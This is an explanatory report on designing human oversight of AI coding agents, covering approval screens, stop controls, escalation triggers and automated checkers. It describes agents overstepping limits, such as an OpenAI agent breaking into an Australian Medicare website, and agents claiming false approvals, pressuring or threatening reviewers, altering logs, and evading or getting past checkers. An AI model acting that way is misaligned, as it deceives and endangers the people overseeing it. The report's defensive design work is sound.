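The designers based the timing and amount of detail on a pilot with 12 people. Participants rarely used a permanent side panel that listed every tactic so far, so the designers replaced it with a summary that users could open when they wanted. The first warning sometimes appeared before participants had finished reading the reply it referred to, so the designers delayed it. The trial tested the notice, tags and summary together in a single session, so it can't show which of them helped or whether people would start to ignore them over time.

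Making a reviewer distrust an agent prevents nothing if the reviewer still approves its request. Compared with the group without it, DISARM lowered people's trust in the chatbot's intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, but lowered their intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. People with DISARM also continued the conversation without any objection in about 40% of their messages.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle for reviewers. DISARM avoided them because its chatbot wrote down its planned tactic before each reply and the interface displayed it. An agent that is really trying to deceive its reviewer won't provide such a plan. When Smith and colleagues had a model look for tactics in the text alone, it agreed with human raters only slightly more than chance, and the raters agreed only moderately with each other.

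AI Watchdog had no such help. Each person in the group that could dismiss its warnings saw 28 replies, ten of which used a scripted manipulation tactic. AI Watchdog missed about one of the ten and raised about four false alerts per person. Roughly two-thirds of its alerts were therefore correct, but only because more than a third of the replies were manipulative. If one request in 1,000 were manipulative, the same error rates would make about one alert in 260 correct, and a reviewer would soon learn to dismiss them all. Neither trial was designed to measure whether warnings make people reject good advice.

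Warnings based on records should be more reliable than warnings based on tone. When an agent writes "you already approved this" and the log contains no such approval, software can easily detect the mismatch and display it next to the claim. The reviewer then has a reason to refuse whether the claim is manipulation or an honest mistake, which may be hard for a detector to distinguish.

### Making the reviewer think first

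Some screens use cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. For example, a person might have to record her own judgement before she sees the machine's. Research reviewed by Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that this reduced overreliance on AI in some single decisions. But in a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, three versions of the technique failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

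Making people write a reply to each warning before continuing didn't clearly help in AI Watchdog either. The group that had to do this followed 63% of the manipulative suggestions, which wasn't significantly different from the groups with no warnings or with warnings they could dismiss. But people could type anything, and they had already read the chatbot's message when they were asked to reply, so the trial is weak evidence on whether it helps to ask a question before the agent makes its case.

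An approval prompt could do this by first showing the command and the independent facts and hiding the agent's explanation. The screen would ask the reviewer for a short prediction, such as how many of her colleagues' branches the command would delete, and reveal the explanation after she answered. A wrong answer would show that she had misread the command while she could still refuse it. This would give her some of the protection that Anthropic gives its automated checker by hiding the agent's prose.

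If the screen asked a ten-second question on each of 100 prompts a day, answering would take a reviewer about 17 minutes, and reviewers would probably start typing nonsense or switch the prompts off. Asking only about the two or three actions a day that are hardest to undo would take less than a minute.

Changing how warnings look can slow habituation. In one security study that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, temporarily blocking a risky choice made people two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. Designers should vary what the warning highlights but keep the buttons in the same place, since a reviewer in a hurry may press the wrong one if their positions change. They can also avoid interrupting reviewers during other work, because people are more likely to disregard a warning that interrupts them. An agent waiting for approval can often wait a few more minutes until the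 reviewer finishes her task.

Participants in the first Magentic-UI study also asked to be able to suggest an alternative to an action, instead of only accepting or rejecting it. For example, a reviewer who can allow the deletion of only her own four branches doesn't have to choose between risking her colleagues' work and leaving the job undone.

### Plans and groups of actions

Reviewing a plan takes less time than reviewing every command in it, and users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than other requests. However, an agent makes some decisions only after it has started, and it may depart from the plan. An approved plan is therefore safest when software can enforce it. If the plan is to delete four named branches from one laptop, the software can allow those four deletions and send anything else to the reviewer.

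Small plans are easier to enforce and check. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* split large tasks into parts they could test separately, and one kept a list of things the agent must never delete. They also complained that they had to review all of an agent's code again each time it fixed a mistake, because it might have changed something else. A screen can reduce this work by showing every difference from the last version the reviewer approved. The software must find the differences itself, since an agent's own list could leave some out.

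Grouping routine actions saves time. Instead of 40 requests to read files in the project folder, the reviewer might see one. But one careless click then approves all 40 actions, so a group should contain only actions of the same kind, in the same place, that do no lasting damage. Fixed rules should determine what goes in a group. If the agent could choose, it might put a deletion among 39 harmless reads, by accident or to hide it. Reading files that contain passwords can also be risky, so those requests should stay separate.

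### Delays, defaults and stop controls

None of these interface trials tested a delay before irreversible actions, a default for unanswered requests or a stop control. The case for each rests on how agents are known to fail and on a comparison of the drawbacks of including it and leaving it out.

A delay gives people a chance to notice a mistake after the reviewer has approved an action. If the software waits an hour before deleting the 43 branches but tells only the reviewer, she will probably spend the hour on something else. If it also notifies the six colleagues whose branches are on the list, any of them can object. The agent shouldn't be able to shorten the delay by claiming urgency, but a person with the right authority should. Making the action reversible is often simpler. The software could move the branches to an archive and delete them after 30 days, and the agent could carry on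 at once.

The software also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. In the earlier example, approving a dangerous action lost 10,000 minutes of work. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, letting an unanswered request through would lose 10 minutes of work on average. If each minute of waiting also wastes a minute of someone's work, holding the request for more than 10 minutes would waste more time than letting it through. For bulk deletions, one request in 20 might be dangerous. The average loss would then be 500 minutes, so it would be worth waiting a full working day for an answer.

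A single time limit for every request would be too strict for some actions and too lax for others. Actions that are easy to undo can go ahead after a short wait, or without asking at all. Anything that does lasting damage should stay on hold until someone approves it, while the agent works on parts of the task that don't depend on it. Otherwise a deletion could go ahead just because the reviewer was away from her desk. The screen should show what will happen if she doesn't answer, and when, so that she can tell a real deadline from one the agent has made up.

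Pausing an agent can sometimes do harm. If it is moving customers' orders from one database to another, stopping halfway could leave some orders in neither. The job's designers need to decide beforehand where it can safely stop, perhaps after each batch of orders, and how to restore the old database if something goes wrong. The review screen could then offer two choices: stop at the end of the current batch, in 40 seconds, or stop now and leave 300 orders incomplete. If the agent is sending those orders to a stranger, the reviewer should stop it now. The figures must come from the software that runs the job, because an agent could exaggerate the harm of stopping in order to keep running.

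A stop control should work without the agent's cooperation, because a message asking the agent to stop works only if the agent reads it and complies. The control should block new actions immediately, then withdraw the agent's credentials and cancel anything it has scheduled. It should let a batch finish first only if the reviewer has chosen that. Until all of this is done, the screen should list what is still running, so that the reviewer doesn't assume the agent is contained when only the conversation has paused.

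Reviewers will use the stop button more readily if they lose little work by stopping. One of the interviewed developers found that correcting an agent midway didn't work, so he had to stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again. If stopping also meant losing an hour of good work, he would have a reason to let a doubtful run continue. The software should therefore save the work and the log when it stops an agent, and let the reviewer restart from an earlier step. The stop button then doesn't need a confirmation prompt.

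## What should a reviewer do when the behaviour escalates?

Once the stop button works, the reviewer needs to know when to press it and what to do next. Most refusals don't need a special procedure. For example, the developer refuses to let the agent delete 43 branches, the agent then proposes deleting only the four that are hers, and she approves. She needs a procedure when the agent's actions become broader or more severe, or when it puts more pressure on her after she refuses.

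The closest published guidance deals with much larger emergencies. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, advise governments and AI companies on systems that escape human oversight, with potentially catastrophic results. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers incidents so severe that containing them could mean shutting down power supplies. A developer with a stubborn coding agent needs less drastic measures but can still use parts of both plans. The rest of the procedure below is inferred from how agents have misled and pressured people, and the whole procedure still needs testing.

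### Seven steps

| Step | What the reviewer does | Where the advice comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops new actions, or lets a batch finish if halting halfway would do damage | Published for large incidents, inferred for a single agent |
| Stop debating | Sends one short message and answers no more arguments | Inferred |
| Preserve the record | Copies the requests, refusals and log to a place the agent can't reach | Protected logs are published guidance; copying them at this point is inferred |
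| Check the facts | Asks a person or a system that the agent doesn't control | Inferred |
| Refer the case | Passes it to a named person, who confirms receipt | Somani and colleagues recommend a set procedure; the details are inferred |
| Contain | Cuts off the agent's access if a set trigger is met | Published for large incidents, inferred for a single agent |
| Resume | Waits for another person to decide | Gruetzemacher recommends verification first; leaving it to another person is inferred |

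Suppose a developer refuses to let an AI agent delete some code branches, and it replies that her team leader approved the deletion that morning. If she pauses the agent, she can take an hour to reach the team leader without the risk that it finds another way to delete the branches in the meantime. Gruetzemacher compares automatic halts for AI systems with the mechanisms that suspend share trading when prices plunge or shut down a nuclear reactor. These mechanisms act when a measurement crosses a limit, without waiting for anyone to find the cause, and people can investigate before resetting them.

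The reviewer should then stop arguing, because each reply gives the agent another chance to persuade her and lets the agent learn what she is worried about. The agent that attacked myNetwork replaced its malicious code each time someone flagged it. She can still ask for something she can verify herself, such as a list of the branches, but asking the agent to justify itself will only get her more arguments. With a standard reply, such as "Paused. A colleague will decide", she doesn't have to write one while she is angry or worried.

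The reviewer should protect the record before anyone restarts the agent or tidies up, because the agent may rewrite it, as the one in the myNetwork case did. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, lists an uneditable database of agents' actions among its possible safeguards. This step takes seconds if such a log exists. Otherwise, the developer should save the exact command, her refusals, the agent's claim about the team leader, and the times.

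To check the claim, she calls the team leader on the number in the staff directory. She doesn't use contact details from the agent's message or run any script the agent offers as proof. It helps to limit this step to about ten minutes. If she still can't tell what happened, she has a reason to refer the case, and the next person may have access to better records.

A reviewer who refers a case should state what the agent asked for, what she refused, what she has checked, what is still running and the deadline for a decision. She remains responsible for the case until the other person confirms that they have taken it, because they may not have read the referral.

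Containment goes further than a pause by withdrawing the agent's credentials, cutting its network access and cancelling anything it has scheduled. This can disrupt other people's work for hours, so it needs a definite trigger. Once the trigger is met, though, the reviewer should contain the agent immediately and leave the checks and the referral until afterwards. Gruetzemacher argues that a response to a large incident has to work even when detection and verification work badly, and the same applies to containment. Where possible, she should preserve the evidence, for example by disconnecting a machine instead of wiping it.

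Having someone else decide whether to resume keeps the developer's wish to finish the clean-up from influencing the decision. It also gives the agent less reason to pressure her, since she can't restart it. The person who decides should be able to say what has changed since the stop. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat brings back the original danger, and he suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode". For the coding agent, that could mean new credentials, permission to read files but not change them, and a list of the earlier refusals attached to the task. For a developer who works alone, waiting until the next morning is a poor substitute for a second person, but it is better than restarting the agent in the middle of an argument.

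### When to refer and when to contain

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Shamir and colleagues report that the officials in RAND Europe's exercises wanted such thresholds agreed in advance. An employer can set them more easily than a government because it knows what its own agents may do.

Two people reading the same log should agree on whether a trigger has occurred. "The agent used a credential that isn't on its list" passes this test, but "the agent seems deceptive" doesn't. The following examples are invented.

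| | Pause and refer | Contain at once |
|---|---|---|
| Growing reach | The agent tries another route to something the reviewer refused | It carries out an action she refused |
| | It asks for access to a machine outside its task | It uses a credential nobody gave it, or enters a machine outside its task |
| | It asks to affect more people than its last refused request would have | It alters a log or interferes with the stop control |
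| Growing pressure | It makes the same request a third time without new evidence | It threatens someone |
| | It claims an approval that the log doesn't contain | It forges an approval or invents a supporter |
| | It cites a deadline that nobody can confirm | It asks other people to approve the action and hides the refusal from them |

The limit of three requests comes from Anthropic's automated checker and may not be right for human reviewers. An employer can adjust it after seeing how often the third request turns out to be harmless.

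An agent could also stay below every limit by asking twice, citing one doubtful deadline and then trying another route. A combined trigger deals with this. For example, the reviewer could contain the agent after any three of the signs in the "pause and refer" column. The warning system by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is a loose precedent. It lists seven indicators of a loss of control, including deception, manipulation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and rates the overall danger from 0 to 5. One sign of level 4 is three or more indicators in a single case. The levels describe how far the problem has spread across AI systems in general, so an employer can borrow the idea of counting signs together but not the scale.

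Software should watch for most of the signs of an agent's growing reach, since a reviewer won't see the agent log in to another machine while she is reading its summary. It should count signs over the whole task, even if the agent opens a new session. An agent that can read the company's documents might find the limits and stop just short of them, so someone should occasionally review runs that ended one sign below a limit.

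### Why fix the rules in advance?

A reviewer under pressure has to judge the agent's argument when she is least able to judge it well. With a rule about third requests, she only has to check whether this is the third request, which is easier. She can also tell an impatient manager that she held up the release because she was following the procedure, not by personal choice.

Vague rules don't have this advantage. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it isn't clear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Those frameworks govern whole models, but the same wording would cause trouble for a reviewer overseeing a single agent, who would have to make the case for stopping it every time.

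Isaak Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues that organisations should agree on "if-then" responses in advance and show one another how a warning leads to a decision. His evidence comes from other fields, namely nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. He says organisations put too little into preparing because whoever prepares bears the burden, while the benefit is spread among many others. For example, a team that pauses its agent loses an afternoon of work, and the colleagues whose branches this saves may never hear about it.

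### Where fixed rules fail

No list of triggers covers everything an agent might do, and Somani and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs. The rules therefore need to let a reviewer pause any agent whose actions she can't explain, even if no trigger applies.

Gruetzemacher's plan depends on knowing what kind of incident is under way. For accidents, he recommends automatic halts that people can reset quickly. For a system that is working against its operators, he recommends measures that grow stronger in stages, with more senior approval for each stage, and each kept in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. A reviewer usually can't tell an accident from an attack, but she can halt the agent quickly in either case and wait to restart it until someone has verified that there is no threat. This will keep some agents paused for longer than necessary after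 accidents.

Rules can also produce more referrals than anyone can read. Suppose 100 reviewers each handle 100 requests a day, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. If the triggers catch eight of the ten dangerous requests but also go off for 1% of the harmless ones, the security team gets about 108 referrals a day. Reading them at 15 minutes each would take 27 hours, so the team will start approving referrals by habit, just as tired reviewers approve prompts. Stricter triggers that go off for 0.1% of harmless requests might catch only seven of the ten, but they would produce about 17 referrals, which the team could read properly in just over four hours. Every month, an employer should check how often each trigger finds a problem and drop those that almost never do, except those that guard against rare disasters.

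The hardest cases involve agents that keep something safe. Gruetzemacher recommends that the system disconnect by default if an automatic halt is compromised. That makes sense for an agent that could spread to other machines, but it would be a bad rule for one that controls the temperature in a vaccine store, unless a simple thermostat takes over.

He also argues that leaders will authorise a shutdown more readily if they know the harm will be manageable. The same probably applies to reviewers, who will hesitate less before stopping the agent if the staff have practised running the vaccine store by hand. If nobody can run the store without the agent, the reviewer has no real power to stop it, and the employer should fix that before putting the agent in charge.

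### A second reviewer

Having a second person check risky actions helps less when both reviewers look at the same screen, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If each reviewer misses 30% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. But suppose 20% of dangerous actions look harmless because the screen leaves out a crucial fact, such as who owns the branches. Both reviewers will miss all of these. If each still misses 30% overall, each misses one in eight of the rest. Even if those remaining mistakes are unrelated, both reviewers will miss about 21% of dangerous actions.

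| Who checks | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% |
| Two reviewers, if their mistakes were unrelated | 9% |
| Two reviewers with the same incomplete screen | 21% |
| One reviewer who has the missing fact | 12.5% |
| Two reviewers, one of whom has the missing fact | 4% |

The figures are invented, and the last two rows depend on the assumption that showing the missing fact makes the hidden dangers as easy to spot as the others. Still, an employer should probably improve the screen before adding a reviewer, because in these figures one person with the right information misses fewer dangerous actions than two people without it. Having two people search together also didn't help in the visual-search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues.

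A second reviewer is more useful if she starts from different evidence. She could, for instance, query the server herself and read the agent's explanation last. She should also record her decision before she sees her colleague's. Otherwise she may just agree with it, or each of them may relax because the other is checking. The employer can put planted cases through the whole process to find out how often both reviewers miss them.

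Under EU law, at least two competent people must have "separately verified and confirmed" a match from certain high-risk biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The rule has exceptions, including some in policing and border control. Someone who signs after only reading a colleague's conclusion wouldn't have verified the match separately.

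Letting either of two reviewers block an action increases false alarms. If each reviewer stops 10% of harmless actions and their mistakes are unrelated, together they could stop as many as 19%. The second check is therefore best saved for actions that are hard to undo and for decisions to restart a contained agent.

### A warning that reached the wrong inbox

Detecting a problem achieves little if the warning doesn't reach someone who can act on it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency.

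*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes what happened next, based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The break-in took place on 19 June, Canberra time, although Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 July when he announced it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

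Staff at the agency found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox on a Friday afternoon. They began validating the report on the Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on the Tuesday. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

It therefore took OpenAI up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". A short early warning would have let the agency close the portal while OpenAI went on investigating. Companies can avoid this delay by setting a deadline for warning the affected organisation, even if some facts are still missing.

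The email offered a briefing and described what the model had done, including reading internal files and creating a test file on the server, but it presented the matter as a "security vulnerability". KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said the government was unsure what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on the technical details on 22 September. A clearer subject line and a phone call might have saved more than a week.

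Australia's side of the process failed too. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, but the warning went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. The government also set up an inquiry into why its security agencies hadn't detected the break-in themselves. The damage was small because the portal held statistics and no personal information was accessed, but a warning about a more serious break-in could have been delayed in the same inbox.

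This was a failure between organisations, but a reviewer's referral can fail in the same ways inside a company. She may wait until she is certain, describe an agent's unauthorised action as a technical fault, or send the referral to a shared mailbox. A time limit on checking guards against delay, while a named contact and a confirmed handover guard against the referral being missed in a shared mailbox.

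### Authority, shifts and support

An employer should let any reviewer pause any agent without asking permission, and should promise never to penalise a pause made in good faith. The promise has to cover hidden penalties too, because a reviewer will learn to let doubtful actions through if her bonus depends on finishing the release or every pause means an hour of paperwork. A one-line log entry is enough for most pauses. If a reviewer pauses far too often, the employer can use planted test cases to find out what she is misreading and train her, instead of criticising individual pauses.

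Reviewers also need someone to turn to if their manager ignores a referral. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments create disclosure channels and protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Any employer can do something similar on a smaller scale by naming a second contact outside the reviewer's team.

There is no well-tested limit on how long a person should review an agent's requests. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, though fatigue may not be the whole reason. Switching to other work after about 40 prompts is a reasonable first guess, and planted cases will show whether reviewers should switch sooner. People who watch for rare alarms may instead do nothing for hours, so they need shorter shifts or other work they can drop at once.

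Agents also work at night. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a desk at all times takes about five people working 35 hours each, not counting cover for holidays and illness. Most employers will prefer to have someone on call at home, which is cheaper but slower. AISI's staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. An employer that can't respond nearly that quickly should stop agents from taking irreversible actions outside office hours. Time zones complicate this. The Medicare break-in happened between about four and five in the morning in Canberra, but it was late morning in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

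A reviewer who has been threatened or publicly attacked needs practical help first. Someone else should take over the case. The employer should answer any public accusation, try to get false material removed, and find out whether the agent has collected her personal information. Her manager should talk to her the same day and let her decide when she is ready to review again. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer who maintained matplotlib, had no employer to do this for him. Telling reviewers about this support in advance may help them stand by a refusal, because a threat is more frightening to someone who expects to deal with it alone.

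### Drills and plans at AI companies

Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers set clear procedures for referring incidents and practise them regularly. Few companies have published evidence that they do. In its 2025 indicator on monitoring and control, the Future of Life Institute found no public plan for controlling misaligned models at six of the eight companies it examined, although it noted relevant passages in the safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind had an early sketch of such a plan.

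Z.ai, the eighth company, had no public plan either, but it told the Future of Life Institute that it had a written emergency plan with trigger thresholds, a named incident commander and staff on duty at all hours, and that it had run a live drill. These are the right measures, but they are self-reported, and neither the thresholds nor the results of the drill are public. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits the company with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure".

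The Chinese authorities may have encouraged Z.ai's plan. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025. There is no direct evidence that the guide prompted the plan.

The most useful drill for reviewers is a simple test of the referral procedure. The organisers send a realistic warning at two in the morning on a Saturday and time how long it takes to reach someone who can withdraw an agent's credentials. They should also send some warnings from outside the company, to the contact address on its website. One such test could have shown Services Australia that no one was watching its inbox overnight.

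### What EU law requires

The AI Act's main rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that the person overseeing them can override an output, stop the system safely and remain aware of automation bias. The awareness requirement is modest, because a reviewer who knows about the bias still has the same reasons to check less.

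Article 26(2) requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, a duty also summarised in Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. A reviewer who needs her manager's permission to stop a system arguably lacks the required authority.

Neither duty applies yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products.

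The amendments do not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, according to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But they allow the European Commission to limit some requirements, including those in Article 14, for certain regulated products if other EU law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies.

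Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies to every organisation that provides or uses AI systems, whatever the risk. It used to require these organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller ones.

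A coding agent that tidies up branches probably isn't a high-risk system, so Article 4 may be the only one of these duties that applies to the developer's employer. A short course on how AI systems work could satisfy it, even if the course never asks her to refuse a dangerous command.

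## When should an automated checker review instead of a person?

An employer could skip most of this training by having software review the agent's commands. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while the testers refused only 143. On present evidence, the checker is the better choice for routine commands. Employers still need people where a mistake could do serious damage, or where the right decision depends on what the user meant.

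Many developers already use automated review. By 12 November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in automated review mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A configuration for organisations that must follow HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still started with manual approval.

### What people added to the checker

Anthropic reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 commands that the checker allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction.

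| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the checker or a person could block a command, together they would stop 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The checker alone stops 89.0%, so adding a person gains about half a percentage point.

The testers tended to miss the same commands as the checker. They refused 15% of the commands that the checker blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the checker's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116, based on their overall rate of 13.6%, and so added slightly more to what the checker caught. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred experiments, assuming the testers saw many different commands. The danger was probably harder to see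 in some commands than in others. Fatigue is a less likely explanation, because the testers got worse during a session and the checker didn't.

Even if the checker and the testers had made independent mistakes, together they would have stopped only about 90.5% of dangerous commands. The testers added little mainly because they refused so few commands of any kind. If trained reviewers caught half of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker missed, the two together would stop 94.5%, halving the number that get through. Employers should therefore test reviewers on commands that their checker has missed, because improving only on commands that the checker would block adds no protection.

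The stage at which a person reviews also matters. Suppose that one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous, and that the checker blocks 89% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic measured that 0.4% false alarm rate with an earlier version of the checker, on 10,000 of its employees' actions. Out of 100,000 actions, the checker would allow about 99,500, of which 11 would be dangerous. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each allowed action would work for 276 hours, and only about one action in 9,000 would be dangerous, which is far rarer than the targets people already miss in laboratory searches.

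The checker would also block about 490 actions, nearly one in five of them dangerous. A person could review these in under an hour and a half, but she could only release harmless actions or, by mistake, dangerous ones. She would have to be trained to find out why the checker had blocked an action before overruling it.

### How far the comparison holds

The testers were untrained and weren't working on their own projects. People who are looking for danger seem to do much better. Scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players decided whether to approve an agent's commands. Over 40,000 plays, they missed about a third of the threats. But they knew the game was about threats, so the result is better evidence of what people can recognise than of what they notice at work. The game's author agrees that several commands were ambiguous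 because the prompt left out facts players needed.

Anthropic's experiment used clearly dangerous commands, so it is weak evidence about cases that depend on what the user meant. In March 2026, Anthropic tested the checker on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The checker missed 17% of them, and with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. The user can judge that better than software can, because she knows whether she meant "clean up old branches" to include her colleagues' work.

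An independent test suggests that such cases are a serious weakness. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that left the scope or the risk unclear. The safeguards let through 81.0% of the actions that should have been stopped. Among the actions that the checker itself evaluated, it blocked 29.7% of those it should have blocked and 31.9% of those it should have allowed, which gives a *d*′ of roughly zero. Ji and colleagues chose difficult cases on purpose and don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%. They tested a version from the spring, and Anthropic has strengthened the checker since.

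Part of that work was a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. An employer should therefore repeat its planted cases after every update. The 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work, because these attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects its agent to do unprompted.

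Anthropic also commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the checker on. The models' own resistance probably explains most of this result, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a checker.

Results from real work favour the checker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of those with the checker and 6.3% of those with manual approval. These results are harder to interpret because users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

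Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that people tire of approving commands and that the checker is an improvement. But he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and points out that the checker still missed 11% of the commands. He would rather run agents in a sandbox with fixed limits on the files and network connections they can reach. Later in August, he discussed a demonstration in which an outside researcher got past the checker. In a few runs, the checker then blocked the agent's own attempt to clean up.

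Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the production systems customers depend on. In the myNetwork incident, a person who had seen the whole change and a stranger's warning refused the malicious code. One refusal can't show how often people succeed, but a reviewer with that much information is in a far better position than a tester clicking through prompts.

### Losing the skill to review

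Handing routine decisions to a checker leaves the reviewer with less practice for the difficult ones. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a machine does more of the work, its operator's skills fade, leaving the operator less prepared to step in when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" when they apply the idea to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

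They start with the reviewer's workload. She is trying to finish her own task while following an agent whose plans, tools and explanations change faster than she can read them. She comes to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent. The agent also does the work that used to keep her knowledge fresh, so she gets worse at telling when an explanation is wrong. New employees may never acquire that knowledge at all.

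The agent may then get worse too. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these will make the next reviewer less careful. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict which parts of its work reviewers won't inspect could confine its failures to those parts.

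The evidence for these steps is uneven. The cited studies link prolonged use of AI with weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. One found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show whether those people would miss a dangerous command. The feedback loop through training is a prediction, and the paper calls it "potential". The loss of skill is easier to believe, because someone who no longer writes commands has fewer chances to learn what those commands do.

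Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a long plan is under way. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives them some support, since experience with agents made no measurable difference to how many silent defects people fixed. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with a second objection, that better screens and records will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can be wrong and that no screen can make up for an exhausting session.

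They propose six kinds of support.

| Support | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Recording a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation; asking what assumption an approval rests on |
| Choice of decisions | Saving approval for actions that need judgement; reviewing related changes together |
| Monitoring of reviewers | Planting known errors; checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same |
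| Training | Regularly doing the work without AI; learning to notice one's own fading attention |
| Workload | Compulsory breaks; alternating between work with and without AI |
| Design of the role | Choosing reviewers who know the work and don't benefit from approving it |

Mitchell and colleagues want employers to combine these measures, but they haven't tested the combination. Breaks, rotation and planted errors work even when a reviewer can't tell that her judgement is slipping. A missed planted error could trigger a break or retraining. The paper acknowledges that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people who know a manager is timing them may leave a prompt open for longer without reading it.

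Doing the work without AI matters more once a checker takes over reviewing routine commands. A developer could occasionally clean up branches herself, writing the command and predicting what it will delete before she runs it. Nobody has established how often she would need to do this to keep the skill.

Choosing a reviewer who gains nothing from approval is harder, because the developer who wants the clean-up finished also knows best what she authorised. An employer can ask her what she meant and let a colleague decide whether the agent may delete anything on the shared server.

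### Who else is responsible?

Passi and Singh object to treating the user as the safety mechanism at all. In their view, a person can intervene effectively only if she knows enough about the agent, can see what it is doing and can control it. Companies tend to give her a way to intervene but neglect the rest, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. She may then become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent.

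An automated checker can miss an agent's bad work when the agent does nothing dangerous. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, one task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The lead researcher checked the labels quickly by plotting the left and right legs to see whether they alternated. But an agent that moves data between two programming languages can shift every label by one video frame, because one language counts from zero and the other from one. The code still runs without errors, and the legs still alternate on the plot. A checker that blocks destructive commands wouldn't catch the fault either. Only someone who understands the task, or a test that such a person has designed, is likely to find it.

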